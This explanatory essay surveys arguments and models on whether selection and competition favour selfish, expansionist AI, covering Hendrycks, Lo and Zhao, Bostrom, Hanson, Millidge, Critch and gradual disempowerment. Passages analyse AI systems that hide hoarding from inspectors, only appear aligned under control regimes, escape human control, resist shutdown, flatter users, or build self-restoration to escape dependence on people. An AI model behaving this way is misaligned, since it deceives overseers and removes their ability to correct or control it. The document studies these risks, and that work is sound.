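Inheritance is also more reliable in AI models than in firms. A firm's goals can change when the founder retires, the shares change hands or a new manager wants something else, which is partly why Winter doubted that selection could act on firms at all. Copies of a model start with the same goals. Successive versions differ more because developers retrain them, but they may still resemble each other more than a firm resembles itself under a different owner. Selection could therefore act faster on AI lineages than on firms,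 whether it favours restrained designs or expansionist ones. Nothing guarantees that new modest AI systems will keep appearing, as new plumbers do, unless people keep asking for them.

The law limits how firms can grow. A firm may undercut a rival, but it may not seize the rival's factory, and competition authorities can block it from buying the rival. Bankruptcy law lets a failed firm close without a fight, and an owner who wants to stay small can rely on courts to protect what the firm has. An AI agent that works for a firm gets much of this protection through its owner. An agent that operated outside the law would have neither this protection nor these limits, and its situation would be closer to that of Jervis's states.

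Ownership matters most for strategic delegation. A human manager may ignore a bonus, quit or misunderstand what the owner wants. An owner can change an AI agent's instructions in minutes, and could publish them if it helped to show them to rivals. If rivals believed that the agent was following those instructions and that the owner wouldn't secretly change them, owners could use AI agents to make the commitments that Vickers, and Fershtman and Judd, described. Where firms compete on quantity, an owner who wanted only profit would then have a reason to replace a limited agent with one that always wanted to sell more.

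## The argument that natural selection favours expansionist AI

When an owner replaces a limited agent with a more ambitious one, or a customer switches from one model to another, they help decide which kinds of AI system become common. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, argued that such choices will spread AI systems that benefit themselves at people's expense, even if nobody wants them. Critics have since disputed most steps of the argument, and in 2026 several researchers published mathematical models of how AI lineages might evolve.

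### From unequal copying to power

The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems differ from one another, resemble earlier systems and spread at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition among companies and among armed forces makes this selection strong enough to overcome efforts to keep AI safe.
3. Selection favours selfish traits.
4. Selfish AI systems that are more capable than people will gain power over them.

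The first premise is the least disputed. Developers reuse data, code and methods, so traits can persist even when a company trains a new model from scratch. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that these conditions are minimal. Developers borrow from competitors, so lines of descent mix, and they make large planned changes, whereas species usually change through small accidents. But borrowing can spread harmful traits as easily as useful ones.

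Hendrycks supports the third premise by arguing that constraints are a handicap. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent with the rule "never break the law" can do, and more. But extra options help only an agent that judges them well. Suppose breaking the law earns a firm $10,000, getting caught costs it $2 million, and the chance of getting caught is 1%. The firm loses about $10,000 on average each time its agent breaks the law. An agent that wrongly puts the chance at 0.1% will keep doing so, and the firm would be better off with an agent that never breaks the law.

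The fourth premise depends on people having little to offer AI systems. Animals and humans often cooperate with relatives or with partners who can return a favour. Hendrycks expects neither kind of cooperation to protect people from AI systems, because the systems would no longer need people and would resemble one another far more than they resemble humans.

### Selfish and expansionist traits

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends this. An AI running a town's water system would be selfish in this sense if it made itself hard to replace, say by storing the town's records in a format that no other system could read, even if it never owned more than two pumps. If another AI spread to 400 towns because it worked well and harmed nobody, its lineage would have expanded without being selfish.

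A selfish agent may give up resources. Hendrycks notes that an agent can raise its fitness by passing power to its offspring, and that elephants evolve to be smaller where they have no predators. So even if selection makes lineages of selfish AI expand, an individual system will gather money or computing power only if there is a further reason, such as towns preferring systems that hoard.

### What developers have done under competition

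Hendrycks illustrates the second premise with a war. Commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous AI weapons may still use them if they expect certain defeat when only the enemy does. These commanders are responding to a rival, not being replaced by bolder commanders. The premise combines such responses with selection, in which careful companies lose business to careless ones.

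Since the start of 2025, several AI companies have loosened commitments, citing competition. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 promise not to build weapons or surveillance that violates international norms. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the executives who announced the change, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. The revision lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any adjustment, and would make one only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

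Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it since 2023 to pause the development of more capable models if its safety measures did not keep up. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that developers with weaker protections would then set the pace.

In the same month, Anthropic kept its bans on the US military using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department, although it said its contract contained similar limits.

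Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each changed their rules in response to what rivals were doing or might do. The military contract is closer to selection, since a customer replaced one supplier with another, but one customer's politically motivated choice is weak evidence about the whole market. Companies also have an obvious reason to blame competition for changes they wanted anyway, as with OpenAI's profit cap. And a looser policy removes a check that might have stopped a selfish model from spreading, but does not itself make any model selfish.

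### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich mainly object to the third premise. Selection in the wild is blind and usually favours animals that protect themselves and take what they need, but breeders select with a purpose. They have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding, and this process also meets Lewontin's conditions. The usual test of domestication is whether people control an animal's reproduction, which is why biologists often regard house cats as only partly domesticated. By that test, AI systems are still domesticated, because companies decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

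Whether a domesticated system is safe depends on what the people doing the selecting want. Boudry and Friederich note that people have bred some dogs to be vicious, and that an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Breeders can also get traits they did not want. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeders unknowingly reactivated a dormant gene. They use the example to argue that people can select with a purpose even when they don't understand the mechanism, so the opacity of AI models would not make selection blind. But the example also shows that selecting with a purpose doesn't rule out harmful traits.

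An AI that understands how people choose might hide the traits they dislike. Boudry and Friederich reply that this could make the argument circular, because an AI would already have to be selfish to want to hide its selfishness. They add that natural selection would be responsible only if the deception built up over many generations without developers selecting against it.

The charge of circularity is too strong, because the argument needs only a few selfish variants at the start. Suppose 1,000 water systems include ten that hoard openly and ten that hoard only when no inspector is looking. If inspectors remove the open hoarders, only the secret ones remain, and they still make up only about 1% of all systems. They will spread only if secret hoarding also makes towns more likely to copy them. If it gives them a 5% growth advantage per generation, they will match the number of honest systems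 after about 94 generations. Boudry and Friederich are right that developers might notice in that time, and right to ask for a reason to think they wouldn't.

Competition can reward safety. Airlines compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although some early critics expected competition to erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not make a technology more dangerous if customers want safety and regulators and courts enforce it. However, passengers choose an airline knowing they will be on the plane, while a hoarding water system does much of its harm to the next town, which had no say in buying it. Reputation would therefore do less to make AI safe than it did for flying,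 so the law would have to do more.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves and compete for computing power without human supervision. Intelligent systems might instead plan their own evolution, which Boudry and Friederich would not count as blind selection. But competition would continue, because the lineage with the faster-growing successors would still gain share.

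### Selecting what pleases people

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which argues that selection for usefulness will make AI submissive, also explains why AI might lack any selfish drives. A living thing has to keep rebuilding its own parts or it dies, and evolution has given it drives that serve this need. If the power fails, an AI model stops until the data centre's staff restart it. This is a reason to doubt that today's models want to survive, but selection can spread them anyway. If the staff restart some models before others, the traits that lead them to prefer those models can spread, including flattery. Flattery can please users while harming them, and the essay warns that flattering chatbots have drawn some users deeper into paranoia and psychosis.

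In April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80% without building a formal model, when economics and evolutionary biology are full of them. He wanted a model to reflect that people will spread the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and that they can use contracts that reward an AI for good results, as employers do with staff whose work they can't observe. If an AI did no useful work under such a contract, people might stop investing in it.

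### Rival advisers with different biases

Competition may even protect users from AI systems that all have the wrong goals. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model wants the patient to recover but also wants to sell its sponsor's drug. With invented scores, the two models might value two drugs like this:

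| | Value to the patient | Score for drug A's sponsor | Score for drug B's sponsor | Average of the sponsors' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Drug B | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

On its own, the second company's model would recommend drug B, which is worse for the patient. But the two biases cancel out, so the average of the companies' scores equals the value to the patient. Collina and colleagues require only that some weighted average of the AI models' goals is close to the user's goal.

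In one version of the game, each company fixes how its model will behave, and then the user tests all the models and picks the best. In equilibrium, the user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model. To see why, suppose every model gives bad advice. The user's score is an average of the companies' scores, so better advice that raised the user's score would also raise at least one company's. That company would gain by offering the better advice and winning the user.

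Collina and colleagues also tested whether a suitable average is likely to exist. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, first with a prompt that represented a human's values and then with up to 100 rewordings of that prompt, which represented imperfectly aligned AIs. A weighted combination of the judgements from the rewordings came much closer to the original judgements than those from any single rewording.

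This result holds only if the biases differ. If both drug companies profited from longer treatment, both models would favour it, and no average of the two would remove that bias. Similarly, competition would not stop hoarding if every maker of water systems earned a commission on pumps. The guarantee also covers only the user, so a town could get exactly the system it wanted while its neighbour ran out of water.

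### A model in which AI lineages need people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, which Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao released in November 2026, includes the first of the features Cowen asked for, but not the contracts. It examines when selection would favour AI systems that help people at a cost to themselves.

Each individual in the model is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference AI system. In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), a copy either provides a service to people or puts all its resources into replicating. Lo and Zhao call the first action aligned and the second self-directed. Both terms describe behaviour, so a self-directed copy need not have selfish goals. Each lineage passes on a fixed probability, f, that a copy will take the aligned action.

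An aligned copy uses a fraction c of its resources on service, so in a normal generation it leaves fewer descendants than a self-directed copy. But with probability p, a shock such as a flaw in shared code hits the whole lineage at once. People then restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. The lineage can also restore some copies itself.

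Theorem 1 gives the value of f at which a lineage grows fastest in the long run. Let r = 2s − 1, which is 0 if people help at random and 1 if they never make a mistake. Let a be the lineage's capacity to restore itself and h the human capacity to restore it. People may also reward copies in normal generations, again with probability s if the copy is aligned and 1 − s if it is not. A reward increases a copy's number of descendants by a fraction B.

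- If s = 1/2, then f = 0, because service has a cost and earns no extra help.
- If s is above 1/2 and rB is at least c, then f = 1, because the rewards cover the cost of service.
- Otherwise, f = p(1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)a/(rh), with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1.

Suppose that people give no rewards, the lineage cannot restore itself, shocks occur in 2% of generations, service uses 10% of a copy's resources, and people target their help with 90% accuracy. The first term, the value of service as insurance against shocks, is then 0.02/0.1, or 20%. The second term, which reflects the help that self-directed copies receive by mistake, is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or 12.25%. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves an aligned share of 7.75%.

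The advantage comes from the rare bad generations. The table compares lineages with an entirely self-directed one over 100 generations, two of which bring a shock:

| Aligned share | Growth in a shock, relative to a self-directed lineage | Growth in a normal generation, relative to a self-directed lineage | Relative size after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.75% | 1.62 | 0.992 | 1.22 |
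| 20% | 2.6 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 9 | 0.9 | 0.003 |

A little service benefits a lineage overall because people then restore more of its copies after a shock. A lineage devoted entirely to service would recover nine times as well, but its losses in the other 98 generations would far outweigh that gain.

A lineage that can restore itself has less use for this insurance. If people's targeting is 90% accurate, the aligned share falls to zero once the lineage's capacity to restore itself exceeds about 6.3% of the human capacity. Perfect targeting raises that limit to only about 20%.

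| Accuracy of human targeting | Aligned share if the lineage cannot restore itself | If its capacity is 3% of the human capacity | If its capacity is 10% of the human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 7.75% | 4.1% | 0% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 11.3% | 3.7% |
| 100% | 20% | 17.1% | 10.2% |

Hendrycks argued that reciprocity would protect people only while they were useful to AI systems. The model supports this, but it also implies that being useful isn't enough. If people help every lineage equally, selection favours lineages that provide no service to people, however much the AI systems depend on human help.

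Ordinary rewards have a much larger effect than help after disasters. If people assign rewards with 90% accuracy and service reduces a copy's normal number of descendants by 10%, a reward equal to 12.5% of that number is enough for selection to favour complete alignment. This supports the comparison with domestication if people reward what benefits humans in general, but customers usually pay for what benefits themselves.

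### What the model assumes

The insurance result depends on copies of the same lineage choosing independently, so that some serve people while others replicate. If all the copies made the same choice in each generation, mixing the two actions would no longer protect the lineage, and selection would favour one action alone, which is the self-directed one given the figures above and no self-restoration. Lo and Zhao consider independence most natural for separately deployed copies, but even these might often choose alike because they run the same model.

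Selection would also take a long time to produce the 7.75%. A lineage with that share grows only about 0.2% faster per generation than an entirely self-directed one. Lo and Zhao prove a bound which implies that a lineage starting at a hundredth of its rival's size would need at least 2,275 generations on average to catch up. They assume an AI generation lasts between three months and a year, so this would take at least about 570 years.

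Systems that learn or redesign themselves might adapt faster. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares selection among fixed behaviours with two other kinds of evolution, including one in which an agent decides how extensively to search for improvements. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) studies systems that help to design the next generation, so their traits spread partly through their success as designers. It predicts that people will at first control reproduction by deciding which lineages receive computing power.

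Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out both the companies that choose which systems to build and any strategic planning by the AI systems. They also say that the likelihood of shocks, the accuracy of targeting and the capacity for self-restoration are hard to estimate. They present their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, so the 6.3% figure is not a warning level for real AI systems.

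### How the dependence can disappear

Selection may favour lineages that stop relying on people. Suppose a lineage can spend resources either on service to people or on its own means of recovery, such as backups. If service is 90% accurate and takes 10% of resources, each unit spent on it yields 8h units of restoration after a shock, since r/c = 8. If a unit spent on backups yields more than that, selection favours spending nothing on service. The change is abrupt because both options protect against shocks, so the lineage does best by spending only on the one that yields more restoration per unit.

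A growing AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy's share of their help shrinks as the population grows. A lineage whose own capacity is 1% of the human capacity would pass the 6.3% limit once the AI population had grown a little more than sixfold. The change is permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, shocks can shrink it again and bring back the incentive to serve.

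People may also stop targeting their help. Checking which systems are aligned takes effort, but everyone can benefit from the results. In the model, some people check and others don't, and each type passes its habit on to its descendants. If both types benefit equally, those who don't check multiply faster until nobody checks. Governments can avoid this by paying for inspections out of taxes. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions and collective decisions could change the result.

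Even if some alignment survives, it may be too little to protect people. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population grow, that self-directed activity harms it, and that both effects increase as the ratio of AI to people rises. If the two effects are equally strong and increase without limit, people need at least half of AI activity to be aligned. A share of 7.75% would lead to their extinction if AI could also outgrow them without their help. This conclusion depends heavily on self-directed AI being harmful, which Lo and Zhao assume rather than derive. People might also lose influence without dying out, a possibility known as gradual disempowerment.

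### Alignment imposed by control

People can act more directly by restricting the replication of systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao study this with a version of the model that has no shocks and four types of AI. One is self-directed, and another complies by serving people at a cost of 10%. A third pays 15% to look aligned while remaining self-directed, and a fourth pays 20% to replicate outside human control. Inspectors misjudge the first two types 10% of the time. The table shows how many descendants each type leaves, as a percentage of what a self-directed copy would leave without penalties:

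| Penalty for a copy judged self-directed | Self-directed | Compliant | Only looks aligned | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 10% of descendants | 91% | 89.1% | 85% | 80% |
| Lose 30% | 73% | 87.3% | 85% | 80% |
| Lose 90% | 19% | 81.9% | 85% | 80% |

Compliant copies do best when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, self-directed copies stay ahead. Above it, the penalty does so much harm to compliant copies that inspectors misjudge that copies that only look aligned do better. Better inspection would help more than harsher penalties. If inspectors made mistakes only 5% of the time, compliant copies would do best at any penalty above about 11%.

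Even genuine compliance may not last after the controls end, because penalties change which types are common but not which would grow fastest without them. Suppose serving people leaves fully aligned AIs with 5% fewer copies per generation than self-directed ones, shocks are rare, and people neither reward service nor target their help. Over 50 generations, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed copies then falls to about 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, of its starting value. If each generation lasts six months, this takes 25 years.

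If the controls had favoured copies that only looked aligned, the change could seem much more sudden. The population would already have been self-directed, and this would become apparent when the controls ended, without any copy changing its goals.

Accurate targeting slows the erosion, which could make it harder to notice. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people kept preferentially restoring aligned copies after the controls ended. On average, at least 87% of AI activity remained aligned throughout the first 50 AI generations. But selection favoured long-run aligned shares of only 48%, 38% and 20%, and the population typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to get close to them. The 20% share was below the one-third that people needed to survive in that example, but an observer would have seen little sign of this during the first human generation.

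## One dominant agent compared with many rivals

A country that penalises self-directed AI has no power over AI systems in neighbouring countries. If the penalties slow its growth, it may fall behind neighbours that impose none. Some writers therefore think that only a single world authority could restrain expansion. Others expect such an authority to be more dangerous than the competition it would end.

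### Four combinations of goals and rivals

What drives an agent to expand, and what stops it, depends on whether its goal is bounded and on whether it has rivals:

| | What drives expansion | What limits expansion |
|---|---|---|
| **Singleton, bounded goal** | Doubt about whether it has met its goal; fear of revolt or of new rivals | The cost of holding more, if its goal counts that cost |
| **Singleton, unbounded goal** | The goal itself | Physical limits, and the point where getting more uses up more than it yields |
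| **Multipolar world, bounded goal** | Threats to what the agent needs; selection for types that expand | The cost of defence; laws and agreements that make restraint safe |
| **Multipolar world, unbounded goal** | The goal, threats and selection together | Resistance from rivals, who may combine against it |

A tank agent that ruled the world could stop at two pumps if it lost some points for each pump, but it might still want protection. Bostrom's singleton can prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy, and that ability takes resources. Suppose the agent sees a 2% chance that somebody will build a rival and seize the tank. Preventing this is worth at most 2 of its 100 points, so it will give up no more than 2 points for guards and surveillance. If it loses almost no points for surveillance, it could end up watching everybody.

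A singleton with an unbounded goal would keep expanding, and nobody could make it stop. Rivals could, but rivalry can also punish restraint.

### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

In 2004, Bostrom imagined human minds running on computers. Such minds could hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and eventually the management of their lives. Bostrom compares minds that kept doing these things themselves to people who knit their own cardigans. They might enjoy it, but they would be less efficient and would gradually lose out to those that hired modules. The result could be a very rich economy with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom asks only what anyone could do if competition led to this outcome, and doesn't predict that it will.

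Preventing growth-minded agents from appearing would not be enough. Error-correcting codes could eliminate copying mistakes, but an agent can still change as it learns or adds new abilities. Some people alive today would also copy themselves as often as they could. Bostrom would therefore change what makes agents successful. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that don't outsource their functions. Bostrom prefers a tax to a ban because it would let outsourcing continue where it was most productive.

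Suppose that half of a region's wealth belongs to systems that grow by 7% a period and half to systems that grow by 5%. If the government takes 1% of the faster systems' holdings each period and gives it to the slower ones, both grow by 6% and neither gains share. But if everything in a neighbouring region of the same size grows by 7%, the first region's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to a tenth after 234 periods. The transfers stop selection inside the region but not between regions. In Bostrom's view, only a singleton escapes this, because it has no competitors at a higher level.

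The argument works only if regulation slows a region's growth, but some regulation speeds it up. Two systems each used 25 points fighting over the well, which was worth 100. If a court could settle ownership using 10 points, the region would save 40. It could then restrain its members and still outgrow its neighbours. Bostrom allows for this by exempting policies that maximise a region's total productivity. The argument therefore applies only to restraints that lower total productivity, such as protecting leisure or art.

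A slower region might still keep what it had if its property rights held, though Bostrom doubts they would hold forever. He gives two more reasons why a free market might not protect what people value. One is that values can drift. Some of the art lovers' descendants would come to favour growth, and unless as many changed back, later generations would slowly lose interest in art.

The other is that people would leave others to pay. Suppose a million people would each give $100 to be sure that art lovers still exist in the distant future, and that a fund of $10 million could guarantee it. They could fund it by contributing $10 each. But if each contribution raises the chance of success by only one in a million, it is worth a hundredth of a cent to the person who makes it. So everyone keeps the $10, even though they would all be better off if everyone paid.

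Bostrom argues that a permanent alliance formed to avoid a world authority would itself become a singleton if it succeeded. To succeed, it would need to have no outside competitors and stop its members from developing in ways that overturned the agreement. Bostrom's definition is so broad that even a shared moral code would count, if it provided for its own enforcement. That makes the conclusion easier to accept but less informative. If every power kept a treaty that taxed rapid growth, Bostrom would be right that only a singleton could control evolution, but the world might look much as it does now.

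### Selection inside a singleton

A singleton that spreads through space depends on distant colonies obeying it. Bostrom suggests giving every colony a basic desire to follow the singleton's laws, one of which would require the colony to pass the same desire on to its descendants. As technology improved, colonies would have to check their descendants more thoroughly, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

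This is not quite enough, because the number of copies grows too, and the checks have to improve faster than the population grows. Suppose a singleton starts with 1,000 copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of defecting. If the number of copies doubles each generation while the chance halves, the expected number of defectors stays at 0.001 per generation. Over 1,000 generations, the chance of at least one defector is about 63%. If the chance instead falls by three-quarters each generation, the expected number of defectors over all generations is only 0.002.

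In a December 2025 keynote on life after advanced AI, Millidge called this problem "mind cancer". Part of a giant mind might start multiplying for itself, as a cancer cell does in an animal's body. Distance would make it harder to stop. A single thought might take several minutes in a mind as large as a planet's orbit, because signals would need that long to cross it, and a ruler on Earth would wait more than eight years for a reply from the nearest star. Millidge expects an AI's territory to extend only as far as it can trust the successors it sends out. A bounded singleton could avoid the problem by not sending out any successors.

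### A race for empty space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what might happen without a singleton. In his model, colonists launch "seeds", ships that can found new colonies, towards "oases" such as stars. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it. Colonists differ in what they want, and each colony chooses its own strategy. If the process lasts long enough, the colonies at the front will be those that advance at the highest speed they can sustain.

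Suppose that seeds travel at half the speed of light and that half of those still working fail every 5 light years. A colony that waits longer can build more seeds and aim them further, but it loses time:

| Years a colony waits before launching | Seeds it can launch | Distance at which one is left | Years between landings | Average speed of advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 10 light years | 70 | 14% of light speed |
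| 100 | 64 | 30 light years | 160 | 19% |
| 200 | 256 | 40 light years | 280 | 14% |

Selection at the front favours colonies that spread faster over those with more surviving seeds. The fastest colonies wait 100 years before launching, although 63 of their 64 seeds fail. If one of them instead aimed all its seeds at oases 10 light years away, 16 would arrive. It would have more descendants at first, but they would advance at only 8% of light speed and find the oases ahead already taken. Hanson proves that at a stable front an average of one seed per colony survives. If more survived, colonists could gain speed by launching sooner or flying further.

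It also favours tough seeds. If engineers halve the rate at which seeds fail, a colony needs only the square root of the previous number to get one through. A colony that needed a trillion ordinary seeds would need only a million of the tougher ones.

Hanson expects colonists to leave some resources unused, despite the paper's title. He compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists at the front take whatever supports rapid growth and move on. Any who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up. They would not take on a project such as collecting most of a star's light if the benefits took too long to arrive.

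The leftover resources could support slower settlers with different values, which Hanson calls perhaps the most serious omission from the model. A second wave from the same starting point, moving at 79% of the first wave's speed, would cover about half as much space, since volume grows with the cube of distance. Restrained types could do well in that space if the first wave had left enough behind. A colony could also launch its seeds on time and then use what remained for art, without losing speed. Hanson's colonists don't do this because the model assumes that they keep the values that selection favoured at the front.

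Selection needs many generations to produce Hanson's colonisation front. *Space races*, a paper on how quickly a civilisation might settle the universe, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, which gives competition many generations to act on. A wave that crosses 90,000 light years in hops of 30 light years passes through 3,000 generations of colonies. With hops of 30,000 light years, it would pass through three, and the founders' goals would matter far more than selection.

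Some astronomers expected selection to favour restraint. Hanson quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves with their own weapons, so only peaceful ones last long enough to settle the galaxy. This could be true of civilisations confined to one planet. But once a civilisation has spread over many stars, a war at one no longer threatens the rest, and a few fast-moving colonies would be enough to start the race.

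In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate. If they coordinate only locally, biologists' methods for predicting the results of selection should apply to them. Bostrom's singleton could prevent a race to colonise by waiting until it knew how to keep its colonies loyal.

### Why visible aliens would be expansionist

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) later used a model to study what we can learn from seeing no such front in the sky. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* divides alien civilisations into loud and quiet ones. Loud civilisations expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy, while quiet ones fail to do at least one of these things. In the model, loud civilisations, called "grabby" in the paper, all expand at the same speed until they meet one another.

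The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. Suppose intelligent life requires six very unlikely steps. The chance that a planet completes them all then rises with the sixth power of the time available, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to succeed. Many small stars will far outlive the sun, so most civilisations should appear in the distant future. Grabby aliens would set a deadline, because no new civilisation could arise independently in space they had already taken.

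Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations now control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume and that humans might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. This estimate is consistent with our seeing no sign of these civilisations if they expand at close to the speed of light. Light from their territory would then arrive only shortly before they did, so there would be few places from which anyone could see them coming.

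None of this shows that civilisations typically expand. If 100 grabby civilisations arose in some vast region, the space they filled would look the same whether they were the only civilisations there or 100 out of a million. Hanson and colleagues leave open how often a quiet civilisation becomes grabby. They calculate that another quiet civilisation is unlikely to have existed in our galaxy unless that chance is below about one in 10,000. The model also assumes that grabby civilisations expand, so it can't show whether their goals, their rivals or selection made them do so.

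*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that machines could spread through space without building the large, bright structures that astronomers search for. If so, an empty sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding, and searching for small artefacts on the Moon might be more useful than searching for galaxies dimmed by huge energy projects.

If grabby aliens exist, a singleton on Earth would eventually have external rivals. Joe Carlsmith, discussing whether good values can survive competition, accepted that a civilisation that limited its own growth would lose to fully grown expansionists. But Carlsmith thought it more likely that life is too rare for us to have neighbours close enough to meet. A bounded singleton that cared about the distant future might still claim some nearby galaxies as insurance.

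### Competition that produces cooperation

Millidge doubts that competition among many AI systems would eliminate everything except the drive to grow. Plankton compete fiercely in open water, where there are few separate niches, yet no single kind has replaced the others. When one type becomes common, selection favours types that exploit its weaknesses. Agents that plan can also form coalitions to stop one agent from taking over. Suppose one agent holds 30% of a region's resources and nine others hold about 7.8% each. If an agent's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the resources in that fight, the large agent would beat any one of the others 79% of the time, but all nine together only 30% of the time.

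Each of the nine would prefer to let the other eight do the fighting, so the coalition needs a way to punish members that stay out. Millidge traces anger at cheats, and even envy of the powerful, to needs like this one. Kindness and friendship also help groups cooperate, and groups that cooperate defeat individuals that don't. On this view, competition produced many of the values that people fear it will destroy, and it might produce similar values among AI systems.

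Millidge lists conditions for this, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, and agents that meet repeatedly and remember what others did. Repeated meetings let agents punish betrayal. In the earlier game, two agents earned 2 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while an agent that defected alone earned 4. If a single betrayal ends cooperation for good, defecting gains 2 points once and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperation is stable only if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds.

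AI systems might cooperate with one another and still exclude people. Commenters on Millidge's talk pointed out that companies can keep agreements and build reputations, but nobody values a company for its own sake. An economy of AI systems could have plenty of trust without containing anything people care about.

Cooperation can also make a group better at expanding. Millidge's example is liberalism, which let people with different beliefs work together and helped liberal societies outcompete most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. If groups restrain their members to defeat other groups, selection shifts from the members to the groups, as in Bostrom's argument.

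A world of many AI systems might come to be dominated by one. Empires have stopped growing partly because rulers couldn't trust the people they sent to govern new land. A pharaoh's general might try to become pharaoh, and officials might keep the taxes they collected. An AI could send a copy of itself instead, or merge with its neighbours. Millidge thinks this may end in a singleton and that the change would be irreversible.

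A singleton that formed by merger might have less arbitrary goals than one that seized power, because it would have to offer something to each mind that joined. An AI that didn't care about paperclips would have no reason to join a singleton that wanted only paperclips. People would have little say if they couldn't join, so Millidge suggests connecting human brains to computers to let them take part.

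### Harm without a power-seeking agent

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how competition could destroy humanity without any single agent causing it. In its main story, companies start using AI to manage their staff, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other until this "production web" can run without people. Courts find it hard to identify any harm because the companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

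Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, then with the banks automating, and both versions end the same way. Critch compares the process to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to change the whole group's plans than to keep one person away. Similarly, shutting down or aligning one company's AI would not stop the production web, because other companies would take its place.

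One objection is that an automated company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could work just as efficiently and pay the profits to people. If every company did this, people would own the production web. They could still end up worse off, because serving each company's shareholders is not the same as serving everyone. Suppose there are 100 such companies, and each can take extra water from a shared aquifer. Doing so earns a company's owners $10 and causes $30 of damage, spread equally among the owners of all 100. Whatever the other companies do, taking the water leaves a company's own owners $9.70 better off, because they bear only $0.30 of the damage it causes. But if all 100 take it, each company's owners gain $10 and bear $30 of damage, a net loss of $20.

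Automated factories that build more factories could cover the Earth under a singleton, but Critch thinks they are more likely among rivals, because competition selects for companies that produce things quickly. In another version of the story, each factory builds five more a day, so one factory would become 7,776 in five days if none shut down. Three organisations that run such factories divide the planet between them to avoid fighting, and each then expands as fast as it can within its own sector in case war comes later.

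In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its user asked. Economies and governments now serve people partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in armies. Countries that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and most tax revenue came from AI, every country could become more like these oil-dependent ones.

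People might remain rich in absolute terms while losing their influence, or they might become poor in a rich economy. If AI companies bid up land and energy prices fourfold, someone whose income doubled could afford only half as much of either as before. Governments could redistribute the wealth, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on governments that no longer needed them.

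This process combines two of the explanations of expansion. Companies and states hand decisions to AI because their rivals do, and those that refuse are eventually replaced. Giving each AI a bounded goal would do little to stop this process. Even if every town's tank agent needed only two pumps, automated industries could bid up the price of water until residents could no longer afford it.

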